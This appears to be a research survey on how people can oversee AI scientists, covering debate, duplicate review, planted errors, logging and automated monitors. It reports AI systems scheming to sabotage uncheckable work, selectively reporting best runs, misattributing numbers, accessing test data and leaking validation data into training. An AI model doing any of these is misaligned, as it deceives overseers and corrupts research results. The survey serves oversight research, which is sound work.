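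### Debate helps on some tasks and not on others

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone who has to accept or reject a single AI-written review is in what oversight researchers call consultancy, where one AI argues for an answer and a judge, who may be able to question it, decides whether to believe it. The main proposed improvement is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

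Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy on several kinds of task, using weaker models as stand-ins for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, which was often wrong. Debate also beat a judge answering alone on tasks where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, including mathematics and coding, the results of that comparison were mixed.

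Studies disagree partly because they score oversight methods differently. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues against scoring them by the judge's accuracy. If a model tells the truth 90% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says will be 90% accurate without overseeing anything. Believing all of Kosmos's synthesis statements would give only about 58% accuracy. A method that amounts to trusting the AI can therefore score very well on a task the AI usually gets right and fail on open research.

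Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much better an AI scores with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. In a simple form of the measure,

score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

where p_true is the judge's belief in the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and p_false is the judge's belief in the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both AIs the same score, so the difference is zero.

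They tested one judge model on 100 grade-school maths problems, using a version of the measure with a maximum of 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, and the judge working alone scored 1.24. Consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single persuasive AI, made this judge much worse, scoring only 0.28 to 0.37. But the experiment covers one easy dataset, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods that do well on their benchmark may work only where correct answers are available.

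Newer studies cover more tasks and more judges, and their results vary widely. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, before and after reading a debate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. They compared debate with showing the judge two arguments that the models had written separately:

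| Questions | Judge | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (Jiang and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, over 100 subjects (Jiang and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 51.2% | 32.6% |

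In the last row, the judge did worse than choosing at random between the two debaters' answers. The row above used the same judge and the same two debaters (GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking), so the difference in results came from the questions.

The result for human judges is encouraging but modest. By design, about half of the people began with a false belief about the topic, which is why they started below 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges. With a group that size, their accuracy after the debate could be anywhere from roughly 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected by chance. A single consultant did not help people (51% before and 49% after).

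Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helps people answer a related one. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about a supersonic crash. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance and doesn't establish this, even within a single topic.

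The comparison of human and model judges matters for most other studies of oversight, because researchers often save money by using weak models in place of people. If debate helps people but harms some models, or the reverse, an experiment with model judges can lead to the wrong conclusion about human oversight.

### Why debate sometimes works

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates debate's successes from its failures. In their version of debate, one AI proposes a solution, another agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where a program can check every answer. The score, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

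| Task | Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the programming results show that whether it helps doesn't depend only on the task. Simplifying the prompt also cut the first gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

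Elasky and colleagues find that in all three successes, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Because the two conditions always occurred together, we can't tell from this experiment whether either one would be enough. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present both this explanation and its extension to fuzzier tasks, such as designing scientific experiments, as hypotheses.

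The explanation is still more useful than an average score, because users can check both conditions before using the method. It also suggests a shorter method. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit.

### What a single testbed can tell

A single drug trial can't show how much the drug's effect varies from place to place, and a single testbed has the same limitation. Jiang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how large such variation can be. They also compared debate with their own method, in which the two models look together for the point their disagreement depends on and may change their answers. Across 12 combinations of questions, models and judge, their method's average gain over debate was about 13 percentage points, but single combinations ranged from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 27.5.

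The standard deviation of the 12 gains is 11.7 points. If a thirteenth combination came from the same family, 95% of the time its measured gain should fall within

12.8 ± 2.2 × 11.7 × √(1 + 1/12)

which is from about −14 to +40. The average gain is clearly positive, but the result for the next task is hard to predict. The true range is probably wider, because the 12 combinations share questions and models. An open-ended research question doesn't belong to this family at all, so the calculation says nothing direct about it. Someone who had tried only one combination wouldn't have known that the gains varied.

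The way researchers choose test questions can also hide the errors that matter most. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, which excluded every question that both initially got wrong. With their method, the models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it provided almost no oversight when the models agreed. That does little harm if the models usually converge on the truth, but the judge would almost always accept a mistake that both models shared.

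The testbed may also be faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports an audit of runs from 15 AI agent benchmarks for flaws in the test set-up that could have affected the score. The auditors found such flaws in 331 of 494 runs (67%) on Frontier Science and in none of the runs they examined on five other benchmarks. On Frontier Science, the main flaw recurred at similar rates with two different models, so switching models wouldn't have exposed it. For five of the 15 benchmarks, the auditors examined only suspicious runs, so the rates for those benchmarks don't describe the whole benchmark.

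Several testbeds help most when they differ in ways that could affect performance. Ten collections of exam questions would show how much results vary between exams, but a set combining reviews, code, forecasts and experimental design would be more informative about open research, even with fewer questions of each kind.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes judging an AI's answer, as the overseer has done so far, from judging the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow the physics, which is output-focused evaluation. Or they can look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which is process-focused evaluation. Carlsmith's "process" includes how developers trained an AI and how it has behaved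 before, whereas Ought's supervision of process meant checking each step of a task.

Most judgements combine the two. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is relying partly on the story itself and partly on a judgement that the suspect couldn't have invented such a good one. The same story from a much cleverer suspect would be much weaker evidence.

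Process-focused evaluation matters more as the work gets harder to judge. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, even if someone split the task into small pieces and AIs debated the difficult points. In such cases, the overseer has to ask how an AI that does well on checkable work will behave on work that nobody can check.

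Carlsmith argues that researchers can study this question by experiment. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, researchers can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good performance on level 2 would be some evidence that the AI will also do well on level 3. Researchers can also hide the answers to problems that experts have solved and see whether non-experts can find them with an AI's help. For fields such as philosophy, where experts rarely agree on the answers, Carlsmith suggests planting mistakes in arguments and measuring whether an oversight method helps people find them.

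The results from Wen and colleagues' automated researchers show how the step from level 2 to level 3 can go wrong. Their agents' best method worked almost as well on maths as on chat data, but on coding it recovered only about half as much of the performance gap. Someone who had seen only the chat and maths results would probably not have expected this drop.

Carlsmith's argument also depends on the AI not manipulating the evidence. An AI that secretly pursues its own goals, which he calls scheming, could do honest work on tasks that people can check and sabotage the rest. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the AI would pass them all. He therefore considers detecting scheming essential to judging the process, alongside trying to read an AI's reasoning or internal workings.

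He is most optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or formal proof, because scientists have a good record of judging such work. He is less confident about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. His plan is to automate empirical research first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried because they think empirical research also includes fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. If they are right, his plan would face these tasks in its first stage, before the better methods exist.

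### The automation collapse objection

*Automation collapse*, an online essay, raises a more general objection to trusting AI research because it passes tests. It compares three ways of using AI to develop a method for training safe AI systems:

| Who designs the method | What people check |
|---|---|
| People, with AI filling in details | The overall design |
| AI | Test results |
| AI | Test results and the AI's reasoning |

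The essay argues that people who rely on test results may no longer need to understand the method, but they still have to do the most important part of the work, which is explaining why an unsafe method would fail the tests. That explanation has to cover the AI researcher, its tools and the tests together, and it deserves as much scrutiny as a method that people had designed themselves. In this sense, relying on test results amounts to having people do the designing.

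Suppose an AI invents a procedure for finding errors in research, and the procedure finds 95% of the errors that people have planted in systematic reviews. To justify trusting it on an AI scientist's papers, someone has to explain why planted errors in reviews resemble real errors in open-ended research. The 95% result doesn't show that they do, however many reviews the test included.

People can avoid the collapse by also checking the AI's reasoning, but according to the essay, this may be hard because the AI might invent new kinds of experiments whose validity few people can judge.

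A commenter on the essay makes a narrower version of its point. People can learn about any process by reading its design or by running it and looking at the results. Both methods need an argument that connects the evidence to the property people care about, though sometimes that argument is trivial. The argument is short for a proof that Lean has checked. For an AI that screens records, it must address the quality of the reference answers and whether the new review resembles the old ones. Nobody has written a convincing argument for a system that chooses its own research questions.

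Another commenter asks why the plan to check the AI's reasoning doesn't fail too. This seems a fair challenge, because people who accept an AI's argument rely on their own ability to spot a bad one, and that ability also needs evidence. The essay also suggests that a good explanation of why the tests suffice might let someone design a simpler arrangement with less automation, though a reply in the discussion concedes that this won't always be possible.

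Carlsmith agrees with the essay that a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe, is partly conceptual work because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. He expects people to be able to do most of that work when the system is an AI researcher at the level of top human experts. His disagreement with the essay is mainly about how difficult the connecting argument will be.

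### When a result carries over

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which covers when a result carries over to a new setting. An argument that it does has to show either that the factors that produced the result are also present there, or that people can measure how those factors differ and adjust for them.

Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in people under 60 and by 4 points in older people. In a trial where 80% of patients are under 60, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points. In a town where only 30% are under 60, the average would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 points. In general,

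effect in the new setting = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share in the new setting)

Nobody needs to repeat the trial in the town, but the calculation assumes that age is the only difference that matters. It also fails if the town has many people the trial never included, such as patients on another drug that interferes with this one, because the trial didn't measure the drug's effect on them.

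The same reasoning applies to Elasky and colleagues' result. Where debate worked, its main benefit was to reduce the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The strongest Qwen model got about 26 of every 100 programming problems wrong, so a 9-point reduction would prevent about 2.3 wrong approvals per 100 answers (26 × 0.09). The experts who checked Kosmos found that about 42% of its synthesis statements were inaccurate. If everything else were the same, debate would prevent about 3.8 wrong approvals per 100 synthesis statements.

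Everything else is unlikely to be the same. The 9 points depended on a critic that was better than the judge and a judge that checked the critic's claims. Researchers can measure some of these factors in the new setting, but not all of them:

| Factor | In a systematic review | In open-ended research |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the AI's answers are wrong | Have people check a sample | Experts can sometimes check single statements, as with Kosmos |
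| Whether the critic spots errors better than the judge | Score both against the reference answers | Possible only for questions that experts have already studied |
| Whether the judge checks the critic's claims | Read the transcripts | Read the transcripts |
| Whether the critic helps find omissions | Compare its suggestions with the missed studies | No list of omissions exists |

For a review, people could fill in every row with reasonable effort, so they have a good chance of predicting whether debate would help. For open research, only the judge's behaviour is as easy to measure as it is for a review. Missing hypotheses are like patients a trial never included. Elasky and colleagues' judges decided whether a proposed solution was correct, not whether the AI should have worked on a different problem, so their result gives no estimate for that kind of error.

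People could start measuring the critic's advantage in open research with the AI reviewer from Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations. That reviewer has so far judged only bad papers, so they would need its verdicts on a mix of good and bad papers about questions that experts had already answered.

None of these experiments takes a method that worked on systematic reviews and tests it on open-ended research. The closest evidence comes from applying a method that worked on one checkable task to another, where the benefit sometimes remained and sometimes largely disappeared.

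A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could measure what share of known errors an AI critic finds in reviews, then use the table's factors to predict the share it would find in a set of AI-written papers. They would record the prediction before subject experts list the papers' errors. If the critic then found 40 of 50 errors, its sensitivity on such papers would be between about 67% and 89%, so a prediction of 95% would have failed.

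## Which review practices carry over to AI scientists?

Reviewers use several practices to catch errors, and each depends on something different, so one may work on an AI scientist's paper even if another fails. Researchers have tried versions of most of these practices on AI-written papers or on the logs of AI agents. The others are still supported mainly by argument.

### Tracing each claim to its source

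A reader who doubts a number in a systematic review can look it up in the trial report, because the review cites a source for each number. An AI scientist's sources are the code, result files and logs it produces. If its developers keep these files, every number in the paper should have an origin in them, but thousands of entries may contain similar numbers. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that most of the effort of checking an AI-written report goes into tracing its claims rather than reading it.

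*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows how tracing numbers to their source can go wrong. It reanalyses a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems, and an AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run, although commentators tend to describe such failures as invented data.

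Suppose an agent trains a model five times, gets accuracies of 71%, 72%, 74%, 75% and 81%, and reports an average of 81% when the true average is 74.6%. A program that searches the files for "81%" will find it and approve the claim. In the labelled sample, this kind of check accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also tests whether the words around a number point to the right result. It certified 85 claims, and people could trace 78 of them (92%). But these were only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and people could trace most of the others too. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a claim can be traced, but a missing one only marks the claim for a person to check. A language model confirmed more of the traceable claims from the same files, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

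Developers can make claims much easier to trace by recording the evidence for each one during the research. The system in *ScientistOne* (2026) ties each claim to a record as it writes, so an auditor can calculate what share of the numbers match an entry in the experiment log. In Fujimura's system, a single command regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. Outsiders benefit only if developers publish such records, and Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of systems release seeds or traces.

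Good evidence supports carrying over the practice of tracing numbers and citations. But tracing a number doesn't show that the experiment was sound. Eulig's agent measured its simulated particles correctly and then explained the measurements wrongly. An interpretation also draws on several results, so tracing it only shows the reader which results to examine.

### Duplicate review

Duplicate review needs two reviewers who apply the same criteria and make different mistakes. It is harder for reviewers to apply the same criteria to open-ended research. In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026), two experts separately screened 244 documents against written criteria and agreed on 92.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.80. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.30 among the people who judged AI agents' analyses for Miao and colleagues.

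The value of a second reviewer also depends on how far the two reviewers' mistakes coincide. If each misses a share p of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

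| Correlation between the misses | Share that both reviewers miss | Errors left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | about 78 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

An independent second reviewer catches nine-tenths of what the first one missed. With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches less than half.

Two copies of one model may be close to the bottom row. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, although Litvak acknowledges that different settings might have changed this. But the best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93.

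Even different systems missed many of the same errors. In Litvak's comparison, all 11 systems missed seven of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, all 11 would have missed an error only about once in 6,500 cases. Some errors are harder for every system, which is one of the main causes of correlated misses.

Other studies measure how often models give the same wrong answer, which is related but not identical to the correlation in the formula. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), among questions that at least one model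 in a pair got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs. An overseer who measures this overlap first could choose a pair that is much less likely to make the same mistakes.

An overseer who combines reviewers' judgements by majority vote can also discard a correct minority view. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Duplicate review, as Cochrane defines it, keeps the minority view because people have to resolve every disagreement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth only about two independent votes, but nine judges can still raise more objections than two.

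This can make a weaker reviewer the better choice. Suppose the first reviewer again misses 10% of the errors. A second one that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 5.5%. A second one that misses 30%, but with a correlation of only 0.07, leaves

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.07 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.0%

The 0.07 is the difference Hossain and colleagues measured between leading models and weaker open-weight ones, though on a different task. This gain would probably come with more false alarms from the weaker reviewer.

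Duplicate review carries over in a weaker form. The evidence supports using a second reviewer that differs from the first and having a person settle disputes, but gives little support for using another copy of the same model as the second reviewer.

### Committing to a plan in advance

A review team commits to one plan for the whole project. An AI scientist can't do this if its question may change, but it can commit to a plan for each experiment. Before starting one, it can write down its prediction, the data and analysis it will use, how many attempts it will make, and what result would count against the prediction.

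Suppose an agent compares 20 things, none of which has a real effect. As in a review that looks at many outcomes, there is about a 64% probability that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. If the agent must then choose one apparent finding, write it down, and test it once on data it has never used, only 5% of false findings will pass, and the overall chance of a false result falls to about 3.2%. The agent can still change its question as often as it likes, as long as it tests the final version on new data. New data are easy to generate in a simulation but may not exist for a historical survey.

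In rough outline, the agent in Fujimura's system commits each plan to its records before running the experiments that use it, and nobody is supposed to edit the records afterwards. The agent also marks each claim as exploratory or not. If it changes its question, an overseer sees a new dated plan and can tell which results came before it.

There is much less evidence that committing to a plan makes agents' research more reliable. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should register their plans when they use AI agents as experimental subjects, because they can otherwise switch outcomes or report results selectively. The paper proposes this practice but does not test it, and the plans are written by people, not agents.

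The closest experiments with research agents had mixed results. Du and Chung's agents did better with a Supervisor and regular self-assessments, while Wen and colleagues' agents did worse with a fixed order of work. Fixing the quantity to estimate didn't bring Miao and colleagues' agents into agreement. Chen and colleagues' system froze each agent's description of its method in advance, but the experiment had no comparison group without this rule.

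One possible explanation is that committing to a question or a test helps, while committing to a fixed order of work hinders exploration. None of the studies compared the two kinds of commitment.

A plan also lets readers see when an agent departs from it. One of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Without the plan, a reader of the logs might not have noticed the problem. However, passing a planned test shows very little if the test was easy. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents can now produce plausible positive results with very little effort, so researchers should design experiments that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

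Advance plans carry over in a weaker form, covering single experiments instead of the whole project. This verdict rests mostly on argument.

### Logging what was discarded

Suppose the agent in the example runs the whole procedure ten times, each time on a new topic with no real effect to find, and writes a paper about any result that survives the procedure. The chance of at least one false result is then 1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰, or about 28%. Readers could allow for this if they knew about all ten attempts, but the paper describes only one.

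Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

A review team has to log its discarded records by hand, whereas software can automatically log everything an agent does. In *Auto-FL-Research* (2026), the agent records every candidate method with its score and running time, and marks it as kept, discarded or crashed. A reviewer can then reconstruct the search and tell a single lucky win from a repeated result. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, also recommends logging everything so people can review it later.

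Developers also have a reason to keep these logs, which can help agents avoid repeating work. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a test in which six agents worked without access to one another's results or to a shared list of dead ends. Five of the six found the same first improvement, and the agents used about a third of their budget on duplicate experiments.

An overseer can also use the log to check the agent's rejections. Suppose an agent rejected 60 ideas after small tests. The overseer picks ten at random, repeats each test with a much larger experiment, and finds that one of the ideas works. The best estimate is that the agent wrongly rejected about six of the 60, but with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from one to about 25. Each check is an experiment, so this takes far more resources than reading discarded abstracts, but it would catch premature rejections like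 those that Eulig and Kirgis and colleagues saw.

When the log is missing, Miao and colleagues suggest having agents reanalyse a study's data under other reasonable choices. The spread of results would show roughly what the original team could have found but didn't report. This requires access to the data, and the new agents may share the original team's habits.

The log carries over well, but the calculation that reviewers base on it doesn't, because a sample of rejected ideas gives no information about the ideas the agent never had.

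### Planting known errors

Planting errors is one of the few ways to measure a checker's sensitivity on open research, because the person who plants an error knows where it is and nobody needs the correct answer to the research question. The method assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones.

Litvak drew his errors from a list of 62 types, such as statistical mistakes and unjustified causal claims. The AI reviewers found his first set too easily, so he made subtler ones, partly by deleting text. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions of this kind. In another paper, he removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion, and none of the systems flagged either omission.

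Human reviewers are a fairly weak baseline. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. Litvak's systems were tested on different papers with different errors, so we can't rank them against people.

Planted errors also allow a rough estimate of the number of real ones. If a checker finds 60% of the planted statistical errors and finds six statistical errors in a set of new papers, those papers probably contain about 6 / 0.6 = 10. Litvak suggests a similar calculation for each type of error, but notes that it fails for types that no system can find. If the checker has never found a missing control experiment, finding none in a new paper is no evidence either way.

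A checker's false alarms matter as well as its sensitivity. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 planted errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the rest were real problems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) addresses this by giving the AI reviewer a clean copy of each paper as well as three copies with a few planted errors each. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people instead checked all 316 possible mistakes that an AI had flagged in 60 published papers.

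The strongest results come from checkers with access to the complete research record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves every action an AI scientist takes and includes "audit agents" that people can use to query those records. An audit agent identified deliberately planted false claims with an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, of 96.5%. In a small study with people, the share of participants' findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high with an audit agent as with only the paper and code.

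The developers tested their own system, and planted false claims may be unusually easy to catch because an auditor can find them by comparing the paper with the record. When an AI scientist makes its own mistake, the same mistake is often in the code, the log and the paper, so all three agree. The audit agents did find one real problem. The AI scientist had gained access to test data while developing a model. The researchers traced this to a particular round, restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and reran the affected work.

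Planting errors in papers to test a checker carries over in a weaker form, and several studies support this. The practice measures how well the checker finds mistakes in what a paper says. People can also delete a control experiment to see whether the checker notices the omission, but they can't use this method to test whether it notices that a paper missed a better hypothesis.

### How people behave as overseers

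Most of these practices eventually depend on a person's judgment. In the CoSLR study, people only reported how far they would trust an AI system. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) measured how well people judged an AI's answers when they knew the AI was usually but not always right.

In one experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. They were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of the model's answers. In another, 106 people saw an AI's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

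Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. If an answer contains six correct facts and one bad inference, someone who looks up three of the facts will confirm all three and feel reassured, although the conclusion is wrong. An AI-written paper with mostly accurate citations could have the same effect on an overseer.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, compared with 73–74% for the people who had seen one. The group is very small, but the result suggests that seeing the AI's answer didn't make people more accurate. For duplicate review, a person who hasn't seen the AI's answer has an advantage, because their judgement can differ from it. If that person's mistakes were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong on only about 7% of questions (27% × 25%), but they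 would disagree on about 38%, and someone would have to settle these.

People who first read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, though not overall. The models were old versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the exam questions from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people using a model outscored both the model alone and people without it. Participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that some of the benefit came from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question its overseers can, so the result is weaker evidence about overseeing a more capable AI than it first appeared.

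These experiments used short questions. To learn how people oversee agents at work, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about the software agents they use. The developers put a lot of effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into reviewing the result, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked. They also relied on shortcuts:

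| Shortcut | Why it could fail on an AI scientist |
|---|---|
| Review the agent's plan instead of its work | The work may not match the plan |
| Trust code that passes its tests | Open research often has no test that settles the question |
| Skim the output and the agent's explanation | Omissions and misattributed numbers look normal |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | New research is unfamiliar to nearly everyone |

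One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and became more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because of the correlations between models.

Dhanorkar and colleagues view the shortcuts as sensible responses to having too much to check, which seems fair. Some developers were much stricter with important code, and one said he read and approved every line. The study covered only 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Long research runs would probably encourage even more shortcuts.

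### Spending human effort where errors matter most

People can't check everything, so they should check the decisions where an error could do the most damage. These are easy to identify in a systematic review because the protocol names the main outcomes and the meta-analysis gives each trial a weight. In the earlier example, two trials had weights of 100 and 25. An error of 0.1 in the heavier trial's effect changes the pooled result by 0.08, while the same error in the lighter trial changes it by only 0.02. A reviewer with time to check one trial should check the heavier one.

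Nobody can calculate such weights for the decisions in an open research run. One alternative is to have another AI system read the run and pick out the decisions that a person should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tests this. The test includes 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to a software agent's decision. The monitoring model is given only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision.

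Two AI judges gave the best of eight models a score of about 0.52 out of 1 for matching the decision. Without extra help, three of the models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of sessions for the shortest third of inputs, but in 42% for the longest third. Sun and colleagues improved most scores by first grouping related actions in the log and linking each group to its evidence, but they conclude that current models still have a lot of room for improvement.

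Even a mediocre monitor could save people a lot of effort. Suppose a run contains 200 decisions, ten of which matter, and a person has time to check 20. Checking at random would find one of the ten on average. If a monitor chose the 20 and included five of the important ones, the person would find five times as many. But the other five would go unchecked, and a person who trusted the list might stop looking for them.

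Sun and colleagues also tried their monitor on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, the agent added validation data to its training set, which made its score look better. In another, it compared a new method with a baseline that had a smaller search budget. The agent reported all five problems to the user with the monitor and none without it. These are chosen examples, so they show that the approach can work on research but not how often it does.

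A simpler option is to leave certain decisions to people. In DiscoveryAgent, a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis after each round, and the agents carry out the work in between. Queen and colleagues report that a run with an expert's guidance beat an autonomous run, which makes sense because agents have so far chosen research directions poorly. However, the comparison used a prediction task with a clear score, and a person who chooses the hypotheses won't necessarily notice a mistake in the analysis.

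Concentrating human effort on the important errors carries over in a weaker form, because people have to guess where those errors are. The evidence is direct but still limited, and most of it comes from software.

| Practice | Condition it depends on | Verdict for AI scientists | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing claims to sources | Each claim has a recorded source | Carries over for numbers and citations; weaker for interpretations | Evidence |
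| Duplicate review | Reviewers share criteria and make different mistakes | Weaker form: use a different kind of reviewer and have people settle disputes | Evidence on shared errors, mostly from questions with known answers |
| Committing to a plan | The author fixes the test before seeing the result | Weaker form: one experiment at a time, with new data | Mostly argument; related experiments give mixed results |
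| Logging discards, to count and recheck attempts | The system records every attempt | Carries over | Working examples; the benefit for overseers rests on argument |
| Logging discards, to estimate what the search missed | The list of candidates is closed | Does not carry over | Argument |
| Planting known errors | Planted errors resemble real ones | Weaker form: finds false statements better than omissions | Evidence on planted errors; argument for real ones |
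| Spending human effort where errors matter most | People know which decisions matter and check them carefully | Weaker form: people have to rely on imperfect monitors or reserve key decisions | Limited evidence, mostly from software |
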